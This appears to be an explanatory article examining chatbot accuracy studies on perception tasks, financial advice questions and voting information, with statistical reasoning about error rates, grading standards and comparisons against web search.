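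*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture aren't steaming. It has 544 questions in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When a model had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try, the average fell to 86%.

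If errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time on a single try will be right on all four tries only 89% of the time (0.97⁴), which would account for much of that drop. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean the models are worse than their single-try scores suggest.

The 86% figure can't be applied to questions about voting or benefits because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed at least once, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. A chatbot could be more or less consistent about voting deadlines than the models were on these questions.

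Asking a chatbot the same question several times helps a user catch random errors, but not errors it makes every time. Suppose two chatbots are each right 90% of the time. If the first errs at random, whatever the question, a user who asks it the same thing in three separate chats will get at least two right answers 97% of the time. The second always gets the same tenth of questions wrong, so asking one of those again will repeat the error and make the user more confident in it.

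Full Fact's title describes the first kind of error. The wrong answers about Arizona's signature deadline look more like the second, since five of the six chatbots gave the same outdated rule. Someone who compared two of the six would probably have found that they agreed.

### Where the 57% for financial questions comes from

*AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, September 2026) reported that chatbots failed to answer 57% of financial questions correctly. The figure comes from Saturn, a British company that provides AI to more than 750 financial advice firms. Saturn has a commercial interest in the result, because its customers compete with free chatbots for people who want advice.

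Saturn put 121 questions to 18 models, including free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, and ran each question five times. The subjects included debt, student loans, mortgages, pensions and inheritance tax. The headline figure is an average over 17 of the models, because Saturn left out one that had since been retired.

An answer passed only if it contained every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. If a question has ten required items and a model has an independent 92% chance of including each, its answers will pass only 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰), which is the average pass rate that Saturn reported. HealthBench would score the same answers at about 92% if the items carried equal weight and there were no penalties.

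Saturn's breakdown of the failures supports a milder reading than the headline. Omissions made up at least 55.5% of them, invented rules 6.1% and outdated guidance 2.3%. If each failure belongs to one category, then out of every 100 answers:

| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Passed | 43 |
| Left out something required | at least 32 |
| Invented a rule | 3–4 |
| Gave outdated guidance | about 1 |
| Failed for other reasons | up to 21 |

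At most about a quarter of the answers therefore failed for a reason other than an omission. Most were either right or incomplete, so "wrong most of the time" isn't a fair description. A quarter is still a lot for advice about pensions, and omissions can also cost people money, for example when an answer explains a tax relief but not the deadline for claiming it.

The grading is harder to assess because Randall doesn't say who or what judged the more than 10,000 answers, or how often two judges agreed. Someone also had to decide what each answer must include, and a company that works with advisers might reasonably require more than an ordinary saver needs. The 57% is therefore a weak estimate of the error rate.

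Comparisons within the study are more credible, because all the models were graded by the same standard. Accuracy fell from 54% on the easiest questions to 12% on those that combined several tax rules and exact figures. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. Even the best, a paid version of Claude Opus 5, failed 39% of the time overall and 67% of the time on hard questions. ISD found a similar pattern with price. GPT-5.5 cost about ten times as much per answer as DeepSeek, and its answers were far more complete.

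Which?, a consumer organisation that doesn't sell AI to advisers, also found serious errors. It asked about investing in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, and deliberately gave the annual allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led a saver to break the rules. ChatGPT also said that travel insurance was mandatory for visits to countries in Europe's Schengen area, which is true only for travellers who need a visa.

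Overall scores in that test were 70% for Google's AI summaries, 64% for ChatGPT and 55% for Meta AI, according to TechRound. These scores are much higher than Saturn's pass rates, but the two tests used different questions and scoring, so the difference is weak evidence that chatbots are improving.

### What people would use instead

None of these error rates shows whether people would be better off without a chatbot. Someone who doesn't ask ChatGPT about a voting deadline may search the web, ask a relative or guess, and all of those can go wrong. The effect of using the chatbot is the difference between the two:

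extra people misled = people misled by the chatbot − people misled by the alternative

A chatbot's error rate doesn't show whether voters would have done better with web search. Suppose 1,000 voters ask a chatbot about a rule and 120 of them (12%) come away with the wrong answer. If 150 would have got it wrong using web search, then 30 fewer people are wrong because they used the chatbot. If only 50 would have got it wrong using search, then 70 more are.

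In randomised experiments in Britain, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) found that people who researched political issues with a chatbot gained about as much accurate knowledge as people who searched the web themselves. This is strong evidence that using a fallible chatbot does not always leave voters worse informed. The result applies to people looking for information and does not cover chatbots instructed to persuade them.

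Findings about widely discussed political issues may not carry over to voting procedures. Thousands of articles cover such an issue, and a small error in one rarely matters. A registration deadline has one right answer, and a searcher who reaches the state's own website will usually find it. Stale pages and old PDFs on election sites could cause errors in searches as easily as in chatbot answers, and de la Fuente and colleagues urge election officials to remove them. But a searcher may notice "2024" at the top of the page, whereas a chatbot may repeat the rule without its date.

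Ordinary web search is also becoming harder to separate from AI. Google says its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, have 2.5 billion users a month, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. A comparison group that uses Google today will read many of these summaries unless the researchers switch them off. Switching them off isolates the effect of the AI, but gives a less realistic picture of what people would do without the chatbot.

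A trial of voting questions could borrow its design from *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), which randomly assigned people to research a controversial topic with a conventional search engine, a chatbot without references or a chatbot with references. That experiment measured the variety of information people sought, not its accuracy. A voting trial could ask people in each group when and how they planned to vote, then count how many of those plans would fail.
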